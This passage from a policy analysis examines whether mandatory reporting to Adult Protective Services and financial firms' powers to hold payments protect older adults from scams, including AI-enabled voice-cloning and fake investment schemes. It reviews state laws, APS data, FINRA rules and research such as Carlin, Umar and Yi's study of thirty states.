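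But two other provisions undo much of this. States still choose which types of alleged perpetrator their agencies investigate, and the rule does not require them to include any particular type. The rule also defines "response" as any action that follows a report. One state agency had commented that it does not investigate scams by people with no personal relationship to the victim and sends those cases to law enforcement. The federal government replied that the rule might require the state to respond to more kinds of reports, but that referring a case to an appropriate body would count as a response.

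So a state can comply fully in 2028 without ever sending a caseworker to see a scam victim, as long as it has a written procedure for receiving the report and passing it on. States may do far more, since the rule is only a minimum, but the federal agency still encourages them to prioritize cases that involve a trusted person.

Referral would be reasonable if someone checked what happened next. The draft would have required states to monitor clients and assess whether services worked, but the final rule dropped both duties on the grounds that general performance data would cover them. A mandated reporter may ask whether APS opened a case, and APS may say so if the older person consents. Under the draft, the reporter would also have learned the finding. A bank employee who reports ten suspected scams may therefore never learn whether any of the reports helped.

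### Where a scam report drops out

A report about a stranger has to pass several tests, and it can fail each of them for a different reason.

The victim may not be eligible for APS. In 35 jurisdictions, including Florida and North Carolina, APS serves only adults with a disability or a similar condition, whatever their age. Being scammed does not prove that someone has such a condition, so agencies in these places must either turn away competent victims or treat having been deceived as a sign of impairment, which many victims would find insulting.

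A scam that is already over may fall outside the federal minimum, which covers adults "at risk of harm". The rule defines this as a strong likelihood of an imminent adverse outcome. Someone who sent $15,000 yesterday to a caller who has since vanished may not meet this test. State law may therefore require a person to report a completed theft to an agency that has no federal obligation to investigate it. A good screener would ask whether the same criminals are likely to return, as scammers often do. States are also free to ignore the risk test and accept every case.

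The Administration for Community Living notes in its maltreatment data that some programmes do not accept reports of certain phone scams because they investigate only people in a trusted or ongoing relationship with the victim.

States differ on who must report and how they define exploitation. Texas and California both serve all older adults as well as younger adults with disabilities, but Texas requires everyone to report, while California requires only listed groups to do so. The Texas Human Resources Code limits exploitation to acts by a caretaker, a family member or another person who has an "ongoing relationship" with the victim. California's Welfare and Institutions Code refers simply to "a person or entity" that takes an elder's property for a wrongful use.

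| Fiscal 2023 | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Reports accepted | 192,112 | 120,382 |
| People with a substantiated finding | 75,383 | 49,012 |
| Share of those who were financially exploited | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| Financially exploited victims (calculated) | about 24,650 | about 780 |

California found more than half of all victims that states classified under financial exploitation. Texas accepted nearly two-thirds as many reports as California but found about 3 percent as many such victims.

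The words "ongoing relationship" cannot explain the whole gap. In the states that record perpetrators' family ties, relatives account for about half of those responsible for exploitation. If Texas counted only relatives, its total would probably fall by about half, not by 97 percent, and its definition also covers neighbours and paid carers. Texas must also differ in what people report, how caseworkers label cases or how much evidence they want. Self-neglect appears in 96 percent of its substantiated cases. The definition is still likely to matter for the scams at issue here, since a phone call from a stranger is hard to describe as an ongoing relationship. An online romance that has lasted a year might qualify, depending on how the agency reads the phrase.

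### Findings without a culprit

A scam report that passes screening may still not be substantiated. Agencies substantiated 15 percent of allegations of financial exploitation in fiscal 2023, compared with 46 percent for self-neglect. They found 59 percent of the financial allegations unsubstantiated and closed the rest as inconclusive or with some other outcome. States that use a broader category, "exploitation (non-specific)", substantiated 30 percent of the allegations in it.

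The rate may be low partly because some perpetrators cannot be identified. An investigator can interview a nephew and examine his bank statements, but cannot do either with a caller who used a false number. Cases within families may also lower the rate, because the investigator often has to decide whether the older person meant the money as a gift, and the only two people who know may disagree. The national figures do not separate strangers from relatives, so they cannot show which problem matters more.

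The federal rule does not require a report or finding to name a perpetrator. The reporter need not accuse anyone in particular, and a finding is a decision about whether the evidence shows that maltreatment occurred. Caseworkers sometimes reach findings against people they can barely describe. In states that record such details, the perpetrator's sex was unknown for 30 percent of perpetrators of exploitation, compared with 8 percent of perpetrators of physical abuse. Poor record-keeping surely explains some of these gaps, but there is no obvious reason it would be so much worse for exploitation, so it seems likely that many of these perpetrators were never identified.

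It is less clear what a finding against an unknown person achieves. The agency can help the victim and tell the police, but it cannot confront the perpetrator, remove them from the home or ask a court to keep them away. In the states that supplied data on cooperation with other bodies, agencies recorded contact with police or prosecutors for only 11 percent of victims. The records for more than half of victims did not show whether any contact took place, so the true share could be much higher.

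An agency can avoid these obstacles by treating a case as self-neglect, which requires no perpetrator. The federal definition includes an inability to manage one's own financial affairs, if it results from impairment or diminished capacity and creates a serious risk of imminent harm. One commenter asked for an explicit category of "financial self-neglect", and the Administration for Community Living replied that the existing wording already covered it. On this basis, an agency could help a man with early dementia who sends his pension every month to a scammer posing as his girlfriend, even in a state that does not investigate strangers.

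This solves the problem of jurisdiction, but the case file would record a crime as the victim's own failure to cope, and the theft would not be counted in the exploitation statistics. It also turns the investigation towards what is wrong with the victim, which can end in guardianship. It does not help people like Schildhorn, who have no impairment to record.

### Is it reasonable to put strangers last?

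One argument for giving priority to cases with trusted perpetrators is that they take more money, on average, than strangers do. In *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, examined a sample of the confidential reports that financial firms file with the Treasury. Strangers were the suspects in 51 percent of them. The average loss was about $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger and $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect.

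Based on those figures, an understaffed agency could justify putting the nephew's case first. He takes three times as much, he can be found, and he is likely to keep his access to the money, whereas the stranger needs the victim to keep answering the phone.

However, these figures predate most of the growth in investment fraud. In 2025 the average loss across FBI complaints from people aged 60 and over was $38,500, and investment complaints across all ages averaged $118,500. The two sources are not directly comparable, because the earlier figures reflect what banks and money-transfer firms notice, while the FBI's reflect what victims choose to report. Not every FBI complaint concerns a stranger, either. Even so, it would be surprising if strangers still took only a third as much per victim as people the victim knows. A priority that made sense for lottery scams and gift cards may not suit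 a fake investment that empties a retirement account.

A second argument for giving scams by strangers the lowest priority is that their victims need social services less. DeLiema (2018) tested a similar claim in *Elder Fraud and Financial Exploitation*, which compares people who lost money to strangers with people who lost it to someone in a position of trust. The 53 cases came from an elder abuse forensic centre, where caseworkers, doctors, police and lawyers review difficult cases together. DeLiema used medical records, investigators' reports and psychological assessments to reconstruct each victim's condition at the time of the loss.

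The two groups differed little in physical health or cognitive functioning at that time. Both did poorly on tests of thinking and financial decision-making given after the allegations came to light. They differed more clearly in their social ties. Significantly more of the fraud victims had no children, and the strangers had tended to reach people with no trustworthy friend or relative to look after their assets.

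The sample is small and unrepresentative. Professionals refer people to such a centre when their capacity is in doubt, so the fraud victims were bound to look impaired. A practising lawyer who nearly paid a fake bail bond would never have been among them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the typical scam victim, but it does count against sorting cases by perpetrator. Among people frail enough to come to a forensic centre's attention, those defrauded by strangers seem to have needed help about as much as the others did, and they had fewer people to provide it. They would also have had fewer relatives to call the hotline.

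## Does mandatory reporting make older people safer?

A 2025 review by Kohn and colleagues found no direct evidence that mandatory reporting improves older people's safety or well-being. Very few researchers have looked for such evidence, so its absence does not show that mandates fail. Researchers have more often studied whether mandates increase reporting, and their findings conflict. Even where reports rise, the benefit depends on what the agency receiving them can do, which may be very little if the scammer is abroad.

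### Do mandates bring in more reports?

Kohn and colleagues found five studies of reporting rates. Karen Fredriksen's 1989 study of Washington State and a 2003 comparison of states by Gerald Jogerst's team at the University of Iowa both found higher rates with a mandate. The other three studies found no significant effect, but two of them are weak evidence against mandates.

Carolyn Lea Clark-Daniels and colleagues (1990) asked emergency department staff in Alabama what mistreatment they had seen and reported. As Kohn and colleagues acknowledge, the study's design could not show what effect the state's reporting law had. It did show how a mandate can fail. Licensed practical nurses said they had seen more mistreatment than the doctors or registered nurses had, but had reported none of it, even though the law required them to. They had to go through supervisors, worried about long court appearances,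 and were dissatisfied with how the authorities handled reports.

Another study by the Iowa team behind the 2003 comparison, *Mandatory Reporting* (Daly, Jogerst and colleagues, 2003), examined how the wording of state laws related to rates of reports, investigations and substantiations. States with a mandate had higher investigation rates. The list of who must report, the penalty for not reporting and the deadline for reporting made no significant difference to any of the three rates. The study's summary limits the finding of no difference to these details and calls the mandate itself "an important component" of the law. Kohn and colleagues, however, class the study as finding that mandates do not affect reporting.

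Carey, Hodges and Webb (2018) report the clearest remaining negative result, in the study closest to scams. They studied only elder financial exploitation, across all fifty states and the District of Columbia. According to Kohn and colleagues, reporting did not rise significantly even though states introduced mandates during the period. In contrast, the association of state securities regulators described a "drastic increase" in reports in many of the first states to adopt its model law, which requires investment professionals to report. However, it published no figures, and the law also protected those who reported from being sued, so the mandate may not have caused the increase.

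### Washington State, before and after

Washington's legislature passed its reporting law in 1984, and the law took effect on 1 July 1985. Fredriksen compared APS cases from the next six months with cases from the same months a year earlier and found that the rate of reporting had almost doubled.

The share of cases in which investigators substantiated abuse hardly changed after the law. Across both periods, they did not substantiate abuse in 82 percent of cases, and the unsubstantiated share was only about two percent higher afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kohn and colleagues found four studies that bear on substantiation, and none showed that a mandate raises the rate.

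They suggest that the extra reports may have lacked merit, or that agencies may have lacked the resources to substantiate valid ones. But a steady rate could also mean that the law helped the agency find more victims. If investigators substantiate 18 percent of cases, then 1,000 reports produce 180 substantiated cases and 1,900 reports produce 342, so the agency would have found 162 more victims in six months. If most of the extra reports had lacked merit, the substantiation rate should have fallen sharply.

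The agency would also have had to deal with 738 more reports that it did not substantiate. Fredriksen found that the rate of cases that staff judged inappropriate, or in which they lost contact with the person, went up by 56 percent. Cases in which the person was no longer at risk, or another agency was already helping, went up by 38 percent. A little more encouragingly, the rate at which people refused services fell by 8 percent. (That may not mean much, because a person can "accept" a service that consists of information about other services.)

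Fredriksen warned that the study might have measured only an initial surge in reports. A new law prompts training and publicity, whose effects wear off. It may also prompt professionals to report people they have been worried about for years, a backlog they can clear only once. If prosecutors then don't charge professionals who fail to report, the threat of a penalty presumably fades too.

Another weakness of a before-and-after comparison in one state is that reports might have risen anyway. In 1999, the Washington State Legislature noted that reports to the state's APS programme had grown by about 60 percent in three years, which a law from the mid-1980s is unlikely to explain.

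The longest data series that Kohn and colleagues discuss covers reports of child sexual abuse in Western Australia. Reports tripled between 2008 and 2010, after a mandate was introduced, then stayed level through 2012. The mandate's effect seems to have lasted but stopped growing, since reports did not fall back to their earlier level. The reviewers instead treat the pattern as a sign that the effect of a mandate does not last.

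### Why comparisons between states settle so little

Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) whether comparing states with and without mandates would show the mandates' effects, and GAO's *Elder Abuse* (1991) concluded that it would not. Some states counted self-neglect as abuse, which could make up 40 or 50 percent of their caseload, while others left it out. Nineteen states did not keep separate figures for older victims and other adults. Nobody had data on other factors that affect reporting, such as public awareness or how easy it is to make a report.

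If a state passes a mandate in the same year that it puts up posters and hires more hotline staff, its reports will probably rise even if the mandate has no effect. Causation can also run the other way, because legislators who are already hearing a lot about elder abuse are more likely to pass a mandate. Jogerst's team accepted that public education and professional training might explain part of the increase they found.

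The National Academies' *Evaluating Interventions* (2003) noted that no one had rigorously evaluated mandates, and it urged researchers to compare states that had them with the six that then had none. Researchers largely missed that chance. Every state now requires reports in at least some situations, so the best remaining comparison is between states with broad mandates and states with very narrow ones, such as New York.

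Lacking good data, GAO asked 40 state officials what worked. Thirty-two put public and professional awareness among the three most effective ways to identify victims, while 16 chose reporting laws. For preventing abuse, only six put reporting laws in the top three, while 26 chose in-home services such as meals and home health care. These are opinions, but the officials ran the agencies that received the reports and had little reason to play down the laws that brought in their cases.

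Training mandated reporters may well lead staff to report more incidents without helping agencies confirm more cases. *Required Elder Abuse Education for Iowa Mandatory Reporters* (Jogerst, Daly and colleagues, 2003) found that Iowa's compulsory training had no effect on investigation or substantiation rates. However, *Effectiveness of Nurses' Training in Identifying, Reporting and Handling Elderly Abuse*, a literature review, describes a study in which trained nurses reported many more incidents of mistreatment between residents than an untrained group did.

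### What child abuse research adds

Researchers have studied child abuse reporting, the model for these laws, far more extensively. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), whom Kohn and colleagues cite, found no correlation between states' reporting policies and their rates of reported or substantiated child abuse. Defenders of child abuse mandates read the research differently, and the Council of Europe lists better identification of cases among the mandates' advantages. Neither side's case is secure, however. *Mandatory Reporting* (2026), a scoping review of five decades of research, starts from the premise that it is "unclear" whether any of that research has produced causal evidence.

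A clear result for children would not transfer automatically in any case, because a competent adult can usually send the caseworker away.

Some people who work with children have also turned against broad mandates. They argue that parents avoid doctors and schools because they fear being reported, and that mandated reporters mistake poverty for neglect. In 2022 California changed its law so that a parent's economic disadvantage does not by itself count as general neglect. Kohn and colleagues see the same danger for older people who have poor housing or little food but are making reasonable choices with the money they have.

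### What the extra reports cost

Legislatures often impose mandates without giving APS more money to handle the reports. One APS director told GAO that local officials had resisted putting up awareness posters because they feared getting more reports than they could investigate. Some reports also shift work from one institution to another. APS workers in Michigan thought that certain hospitals reported patients to avoid seeking guardianship themselves.

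Reporting may also damage patients' trust in their doctors. In a 1989 survey of 336 Alabama physicians, 29 percent thought that making a report would harm their relationship with the patient, and half of the 20 physicians in a later interview study had the same worry. Kohn and colleagues found no research on whether reporting has this effect. A patient could instead feel safer with a doctor who took action.

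The most serious harm is an outcome the older person did not want. John Heath and colleagues (2005) studied 211 APS clients in two New Jersey counties and found that 74 (35 percent) entered institutions after APS intervened. Fifty-two went to nursing homes, 16 to assisted living and six to other group settings. This is better evidence about APS than about mandates, although Kohn and colleagues cite it as a reason for concern about mandates. The National Academies panel listed New Jersey among the states that did not require reports as of December 2001, so many of these clients may have come to APS through voluntary reports. Some were probably too frail to stay at home whether or not anyone reported them.

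The figures elsewhere are lower. In Wisconsin in 2022, protective placements followed 5 percent of reports and guardianship referrals 7 percent. Most people who receive APS services agree to them, though about 10 percent of interventions happen without the client's consent, according to the National Academies panel.

Clients' views are mixed. In a study of several states by NAPSA, the APS agencies' professional association, slightly more than half of the victims who received services reported feeling safer, which is a decent result for people in very difficult circumstances. But the study cannot show how many would have felt safer without APS, or whether a mandate had brought them to APS's attention.

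### The case for keeping mandates

The strongest reason to require reports is that so few cases of elder abuse come to light. *Barriers in detecting elder abuse among emergency medical technicians* cites a New York study that found 76 victims for every 1,000 older people in one year. Only 3.24 per 1,000, or about one victim in 24, had been in contact with social services or the police. New York has one of the narrowest reporting mandates in the country, so these figures are consistent with the idea that people don't report abuse unless the law requires it. They would be much more persuasive alongside a similar study from a state with a broad mandate.

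Some victims, such as a woman with advanced dementia who does not know that her savings are gone, depend on somebody else to report.

A mandate also gives the reporter an excuse. A doctor can tell an angry son that the law required the report. That explanation might save a relationship, which immunity from lawsuits does not do. Kohn and colleagues accept this argument, although the physicians in the surveys were still worried.

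Most APS professionals strongly favour mandated reporting, according to *Mandated Reporting of Abuse of Older Adults and Adults with Disabilities*, a brief for states by the National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA) and NAPSA, which also recognises that the evidence is limited. These professionals see what happens after a report, so their view deserves some weight, but they do not see the people who avoid a doctor for fear of being reported. Opinion outside the agencies is less united. When the federal government drew up voluntary guidelines for APS, comments on mandated reporting split evenly, according to the brief.

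Finally, a mandate could plausibly make the public more aware that abuse is not a private family matter, and give professional bodies a reason to train their members. GAO's officials thought awareness mattered most. But a state can raise awareness through a public information campaign without threatening to prosecute nurses who fail to report abuse.

### Wisconsin's exception

Mandatory reporting laws are popular and central to how APS works, so Kohn and colleagues do not expect states to repeal them and recommend narrowing them instead. Their model is Wisconsin, which had no mandate until after 2001 and then adopted an unusually cautious one.

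Professionals covered by Wisconsin's law must report if the older person asks them to. Otherwise, they must report only if the older person faces an imminent risk of serious bodily harm, death, sexual assault or significant property loss and cannot make an informed judgement about whether to report it, or if the suspected perpetrator puts someone else at risk of such harm.

Even then, professionals may choose not to report if they record why a report would not serve the person's interests. Under the state's manual, they should consider what the person wants, whether a report would destroy trust, and whether it might be useless or make matters worse. No official reviews the decision, but a professional who makes an unreasonable one could be sued if harm follows.

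Suppose a retired teacher tells a nurse that she lost $40,000 to an online romance scam. She has ended contact with the scammer and told her bank, but she is ashamed and wants no one else to know. Rhode Island's broader law would require the nurse to report it, while in Wisconsin the nurse could respect the teacher's wishes. APS would probably have had little to add to what she had already done.

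The law is harder to apply if the teacher still believes in the sweetheart and plans to send another $40,000 on Friday. The loss is imminent and significant, but it isn't obvious that she "cannot make an informed judgement". Her mind is sound, but she doesn't know the sweetheart is fake. The law leaves out most victims of a convincing scam unless the phrase includes deception as well as impairment, in which case it covers nearly all of them while the scam is under way.

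The provision about risk to others creates a different problem. It makes sense for a violent grandson who might attack another relative. But scammers nearly always have other targets, as Gary Schildhorn learned when strangers around the country told him about "Barry Goldstein". Read literally, the provision could require a report in almost every fraud by a stranger, including the teacher's, which had already ended, unless the professional relied on the best-interest exception. The local APS agency that received the report could do nothing for unknown victims in other states.

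Nobody has tested whether Wisconsin's approach gives older people better results. The number of investigations that clients there did not accept grew 2.6-fold between 2013 and 2022. Kohn and colleagues suggest that clients became more resistant, or that there was too little time to win their trust. The figure is a count, not a rate, so the increase could also reflect a larger caseload.

### What a mandate would do about AI-enabled scams

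The research suggests that a new duty to report suspected scams would probably bring in more reports, at least for a while, but those reports would help only where the recipient could act on them in time.

The same reporting mandate can lead to different results, depending on which cases the state's APS agency accepts and whether the money is already gone. Suppose a bank employee reports that an 80-year-old customer seems to be paying a fake investment platform. If the payments are monthly and the agency accepts scams by strangers, a caseworker might visit before the next payment and persuade the customer to stop. If the agency accepts only cases where the victim and the suspect have an ongoing relationship, the report is passed to the police or filed without action. If the customer instead sent everything yesterday after hearing a cloned voice, the most a caseworker can do is offer support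 and warn that the callers may try again.

A narrow legal definition of abuse can leave reports unsubstantiated. In Matsudo, a city near Tokyo, the police reported 73 cases of suspected elder abuse in fiscal 2019, and the authorities did not substantiate 60 of them under Japan's elder abuse prevention law. Suda, Wada and colleagues (2024), in *Realities and Challenges of Elder Abuse Reported to the Police*, attribute this partly to the law's limited definition of abuse. Most of the suspects were children or spouses who lived with the older person, so these should have been the easiest cases for a protective system to handle.

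Liu, Hass and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Adult Protective Services Outcomes*, found that the services associated with a decrease in mistreatment differed by type of mistreatment. Meals and home care may relieve an exhausted family caregiver, but they do not stop a scammer from calling again.

#### Do findings about doctors apply to banks?

Most of the research concerns doctors, nurses and social workers who suspect someone in the victim's family. Even the surge in reports that Fredriksen describes in Washington probably included few that banks were required to make. Some months after the mandate took effect, a bill before the Washington State Legislature (1986) provided only that financial institutions "may" report.

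The concern about trust should be smaller when the suspect is a stranger. A bank that reports an unknown caller isn't accusing someone the customer loves, and a fraudster overseas cannot physically retaliate. Fake romances are an exception, because the customer may defend the scammer as strongly as they would a family member. Voice cloning is another, because it can cast suspicion on the relative whose voice was copied.

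Overload could be much worse with automated reporting, though. A nurse reports after looking at one patient, while a bank's software can check every payment by every older customer. Suppose a bank has a million such customers and its software flags one in a thousand each month. If the bank had to report every flag, it would send 12,000 reports a year. APS agencies nationwide accepted about 885,000 reports in fiscal 2023. A bank that feared penalties for failing to report would have little reason to screen out doubtful flags. Steady substantiation rates among human reporters are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with automated ones.

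AARP's *Elder Abuse*, a policy statement from the large membership organisation for older Americans, argues that wider mandates can speed up intervention and that financial institutions are often the first to notice exploitation. The second point is a real advantage over doctors, who usually see a patient long after the money has gone. But an early warning is useful only if it goes to someone who can respond early. (Laws that let a firm delay the payment itself work differently, because they do not rely on APS to act first.)

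American financial firms must already file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury if a suspicious transaction meets certain criteria and involves at least $5,000, or $2,000 for money-transfer businesses. According to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Financial institutions report widespread elder financial abuse*, filings about elder financial exploitation quadrupled between 2013 and 2017. Part of that rise may reflect a new category on the form, but firms can produce reports in large numbers.

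Yet firms said in fewer than a third of those filings that they had also told APS, the police or another authority. Some may have done so without mentioning it. The others' reports went into a federal system to which access is "extremely restricted", according to the Justice Department's *Elder Abuse Prevention and Prosecution Act (EAPPA) Data*. A money-transfer company could therefore have reported the payments that Deborah Del Mastro and her husband sent to Mexico, and fully complied with federal law, without anyone contacting the couple.

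## Do losses fall when financial firms may delay payments?

Letting financial firms delay suspicious payments probably reduces the exploitation of older people, but the best evidence is about the number of cases, not the amount of money lost. After states gave brokers and investment advisers this power, financial firms' reports of exploitation to the Treasury fell by about 15 percent, and police recorded fewer financial crimes against older people. Reports from money-transfer businesses, which mostly concern overseas scams, did not fall. The laws also did little about instant transfers, cryptocurrency kiosks and gift cards, which scammers often ask for.

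### From reporting to holding

The oldest of the federal rules requires financial firms to send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Treasury. Morton and Rosenbaum (2020) trace banks' duties to detect and report elder exploitation to the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA Patriot Act. Filing a SAR does not delay a payment, however. In an August 2022 draft of *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, the main study on payment delays, Carlin, Umar and Yi write that reporting alone did little to limit losses because the money was often hard to recover during an investigation.

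The Senior Safe Act gives immunity to firms that report, but this does not let them stop a payment. According to Kiplinger's *How the Senior Safe Act Protects Your Finances*, usually only supervisors with special training may report the details.

The power to delay payments came from securities regulators. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In February 2018 it brought in two rules, which its *Regulatory Notice 17-11* summarises. Rule 4512 requires brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, someone the customer chooses for the firm to call if it suspects exploitation. Unlike someone with a power of attorney, the trusted contact has no control over the money.

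The other rule, FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, lets a firm temporarily hold a withdrawal or a securities trade. The customer must be 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests. The firm must reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer or will try to, and exploitation includes using deception to get control of the customer's money. The rule therefore covers healthy 70-year-olds and scams by strangers, while many state APS agencies would turn away one or the other.

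A firm may place a hold but is not required to. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its own review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also notified a state agency, a regulator or a court. The maximum is 55 business days, or 11 weeks. Within two business days of starting the hold, the firm must tell the trusted contact and everyone with authority over the account, unless it cannot reach them or suspects them of the exploitation.

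That exception could help a voice-cloning scam succeed. Suppose a customer tells her broker that she needs $15,000 because her daughter has been in an accident. If the daughter is the trusted contact, calling her number on file would expose the scam, since the scammer probably can't answer her phone. But a broker who suspects the daughter of exploiting her mother may decide not to call.

State securities regulators had approved a model act in January 2016 for states to copy. It covers investment advisers as well as brokers and, like FINRA's rule, does not require them to delay payments. A firm can delay a payment for up to 15 days, and the state securities regulator or APS can allow ten more. The firm must investigate and send the results to both the regulator and APS. Unlike a SAR, a hold gives APS a case where the money is still in the account. However, the median APS investigation took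 36 days in fiscal 2023, so the hold could easily run out before the caseworker has finished.

### Banks and the changes of 2026

Most of the laws based on the model act do not cover ordinary banks. Carlin and colleagues count five states (Delaware, Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and Washington) that extended the powers to all financial institutions. Laws that let a bank delay a suspicious payment while reporting it are called report-and-hold laws.

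Pennsylvania, where Gary Schildhorn received his call, may join these states. Altoona Mirror's *Senate OKs bill allowing banks to freeze senior fraud* (2026) describes a bill, approved by the state Senate, that would let bank employees freeze transactions if they believe fraudsters are targeting an older person. Banks would have to notify protective services and the police in some cases, including when the victim has diminished cognitive capacity. This would be a considerable change for Pennsylvania, whose general reporting mandate does not cover theft.

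In August, FINRA (2026) filed proposals with the SEC for longer holds and a new hold that would cover customers of any age. The new Rule 2166 would let a brokerage firm delay a transaction for up to ten business days if it reasonably believes that fraud is involved. The limit under Rule 2165 would rise from 55 to 145 business days. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), a firm could use the extra time only if it kept following up with the authority it had notified, had received no response and still believed that exploitation was going on. The APS agencies' professional association had told FINRA that investigations of financial exploitation "can take longer than a year". A trade group for brokerage firms objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who had done nothing wrong.

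The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* list shows no decision on the proposals between 26 October and 1 December 2026.

The Financial Exploitation Prevention Act would cover mutual funds, which investors can buy directly from a fund company without a broker. It passed the House 414 to 2 in June 2026 and the Senate unanimously on 18 November. *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026) reported the next day that industry groups were urging the president to sign the bill. Funds that opt in would have to notify the SEC and ask customers to name a trusted contact.

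| Rule | Status | Who may delay a payment | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws based on the 2016 model act | Thirty states by the end of 2020 | Mostly brokers and investment advisers | 25 days |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | In force | Brokerage firms | 55 business days |
| FINRA Rule 2166 | Proposed | Brokerage firms | 10 business days |
| Financial Exploitation Prevention Act | Passed both houses of Congress | Mutual funds and their transfer agents | 25 business days, or longer if a court or state regulator agrees |

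### What happened in thirty states

The best evidence on whether these powers work is Carlin, Umar and Yi (2023), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Thirty states had adopted the model act or something similar by the end of 2020, three of them before the model act existed. The states acted at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had the law with states that did not yet have it or never adopted it.

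Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly reports of exploitation rise from 100 to 130 in a state that adopts the law, and from 100 to 145 in a similar state that doesn't. If reports in the first state would otherwise have risen as they did in the second, the law reduced them by 15. Reports were increasing nationwide, so without this comparison, a law that reduced them could appear to have increased them.

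The researchers counted the suspicious activity reports that financial firms had marked as elder financial exploitation each month in 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. In states that adopted the law, reports fell by 15 percent of the average, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary from the school where two of the researchers work. The summary's claim that the law "cut elder financial abuse by 15%" goes further than the data, which show a fall in monthly reports per county, not in abuse or dollars lost.

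The 2022 draft gives a very similar estimate of 14.3 percent, or 0.186 fewer reports per county per month against an average of 1.3. That is about one fewer report every five months in a typical county.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the states would have followed similar trends without the law. There is decent evidence for this. Before adoption, reports followed similar trends in the two groups of states, and neither the timing of adoption nor the decision to adopt was related to the size or income of the older population. The result also held when the researchers matched similar counties in different states, and when they dropped any one state. These checks don't rule out that states more concerned about elder abuse were also taking other steps against it.

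In the draft, the effect grew from 9 percent of the average after one year to 23 percent after two. Carlin and colleagues argue that an empty threat would have produced an initial drop that disappeared once perpetrators realised nobody was acting on the law. Firms also needed time to train staff and collect the names of trusted contacts.

It is less clear which part of the law produced the effect. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that calling the trusted contact resolves nine out of ten cases, and that firms use holds as a last resort. Privacy laws had made such calls difficult before the model act. Some states also began requiring reports to APS when they adopted the act. The study therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, and the power to delay a payment may not be the most important of them.

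#### Where the effect was larger

Reports fell more in counties where people had fewer Facebook friendships with one another and where there were fewer religious congregations per person. Carlin and colleagues take this to mean that the law helps isolated older people most, because they have nobody else looking out for them. That fits DeLiema's finding that people defrauded by strangers often had no trustworthy friend or relative to look after their assets. But these measures describe counties, so they don't show whether the victims themselves were isolated. On one of the draft's measures, the effect was also larger where more people belonged to a religious congregation, which is the opposite pattern.

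The fall was also larger in counties with more investment advisers per person, and there was no effect in counties with neither advisers nor brokers. This makes it more likely that the law caused the fall. Advisers seemed to matter more than brokers, although their effects are hard to separate because counties with many of one usually have many of the other. Advisers have a legal duty to put clients' interests first and often know their clients for years, so they are better able to notice when a request is out of character. If that is why advisers mattered more, FINRA's rules, which apply only to brokerage firms, may achieve less than the state laws.

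### Fewer crimes, or just fewer reports?

Reports could fall under the new law without any change in exploitation. An adviser who used to file a suspicious activity report about an odd withdrawal could now phone the customer's son, learn that the money was for a new roof and file nothing.

To check this, the researchers used an FBI database of crimes recorded by local police. They counted only financial crimes in which the victim lost money, and compared victims over 65 with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. This is a good comparison because a new police policy or a recession would probably affect both groups, while the law was aimed at the older group.

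Crimes against the older group fell by 3.9 percent of the average after one year and 7.2 percent after two, according to the draft. The average was about 51 crimes per state per month, so the second figure amounts to nearly four fewer. The fall was stronger for crimes with losses above the median, which is what one would expect if financial professionals were responsible, since they are more likely to handle large sums. (The median was only about $700, though, so the larger crimes were not necessarily large.)

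A firm's decision not to file a SAR should not affect what victims tell the police, so the crime data make it unlikely that the fall in SARs was entirely a change in how firms report. Part of the fall could still be a reporting change, because after two years crimes had fallen less than a third as much as SARs. The researchers attribute the difference to what the two sources count, since SARs cover suspicions and have a minimum dollar amount. The police data are also incomplete, because the contributing agencies covered only about a third of the US population in 2013 and many fraud victims never go to the police.

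SARs are also an imperfect measure of whether holds work, because firms must report attempted as well as completed exploitation once at least $5,000 is involved. If an adviser blocks a $40,000 transfer to a fake investment platform, the customer keeps the money, but the firm still has to file a report, so the hold doesn't lower the count. A fall in SARs must come mostly from schemes that firms stopped before $5,000 was involved, or from would-be perpetrators who never tried. The study may therefore understate how much money the holds saved.

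The Rice summary reports that credit card cases fell significantly along with wire transfer and cheque cases, which makes the results harder to interpret. Advisers have little to do with their clients' credit cards, and the draft had treated the law as unlikely to affect card cases much. Relatives who learned that an adviser was watching may have stopped misusing the card as well, or something other than the law may have been reducing reports in the states that adopted it.

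### Stopping a payment or deterring a thief

The law could reduce exploitation by letting firms interrupt payments or by deterring would-be thieves who learn of the safeguard. Bole (2025), in a Boston College summary of the study, credits both effects and describes advisers telling family members about the new laws. For example, a nephew with power of attorney might learn that his aunt has named his cousin as her trusted contact. He would then know that someone may call the cousin if he empties the account.

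That seems unlikely to work on a scammer in another country, who probably does not know whether the target has an investment adviser, let alone what the law is in her state. Carlin and colleagues suggest that strangers could eventually learn that these professionals make older people's money harder to get. An organised group that sees many of its payments fail could learn this, but it might respond by telling victims to pay some other way.

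The data do not support the idea that the law deterred overseas scammers from targeting older people in general. If it had, reports from money-transfer businesses, which mostly concern overseas scams, should have fallen after states adopted it. They did not, although reports from banks and securities firms, which mostly concern theft by relatives and carers, did fall.

However, this does not show that holds fail against strangers. Money-transfer businesses employ few brokers or advisers, so in most states the law gave their staff no new power to delay payments. The comparison can therefore measure deterrence, but not the effect of letting clerks delay payments.

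Delaying payment could work very well against a family-emergency call, because the lie lasts only until the victim reaches the relative, which took minutes in Schildhorn's case. An overnight hold would probably be enough to expose such a scam, so an eleven-week hold is unnecessary. The scammer needs the money before the victim can check the story, which would explain why "Goldstein" set a deadline two hours before his supposed flight.

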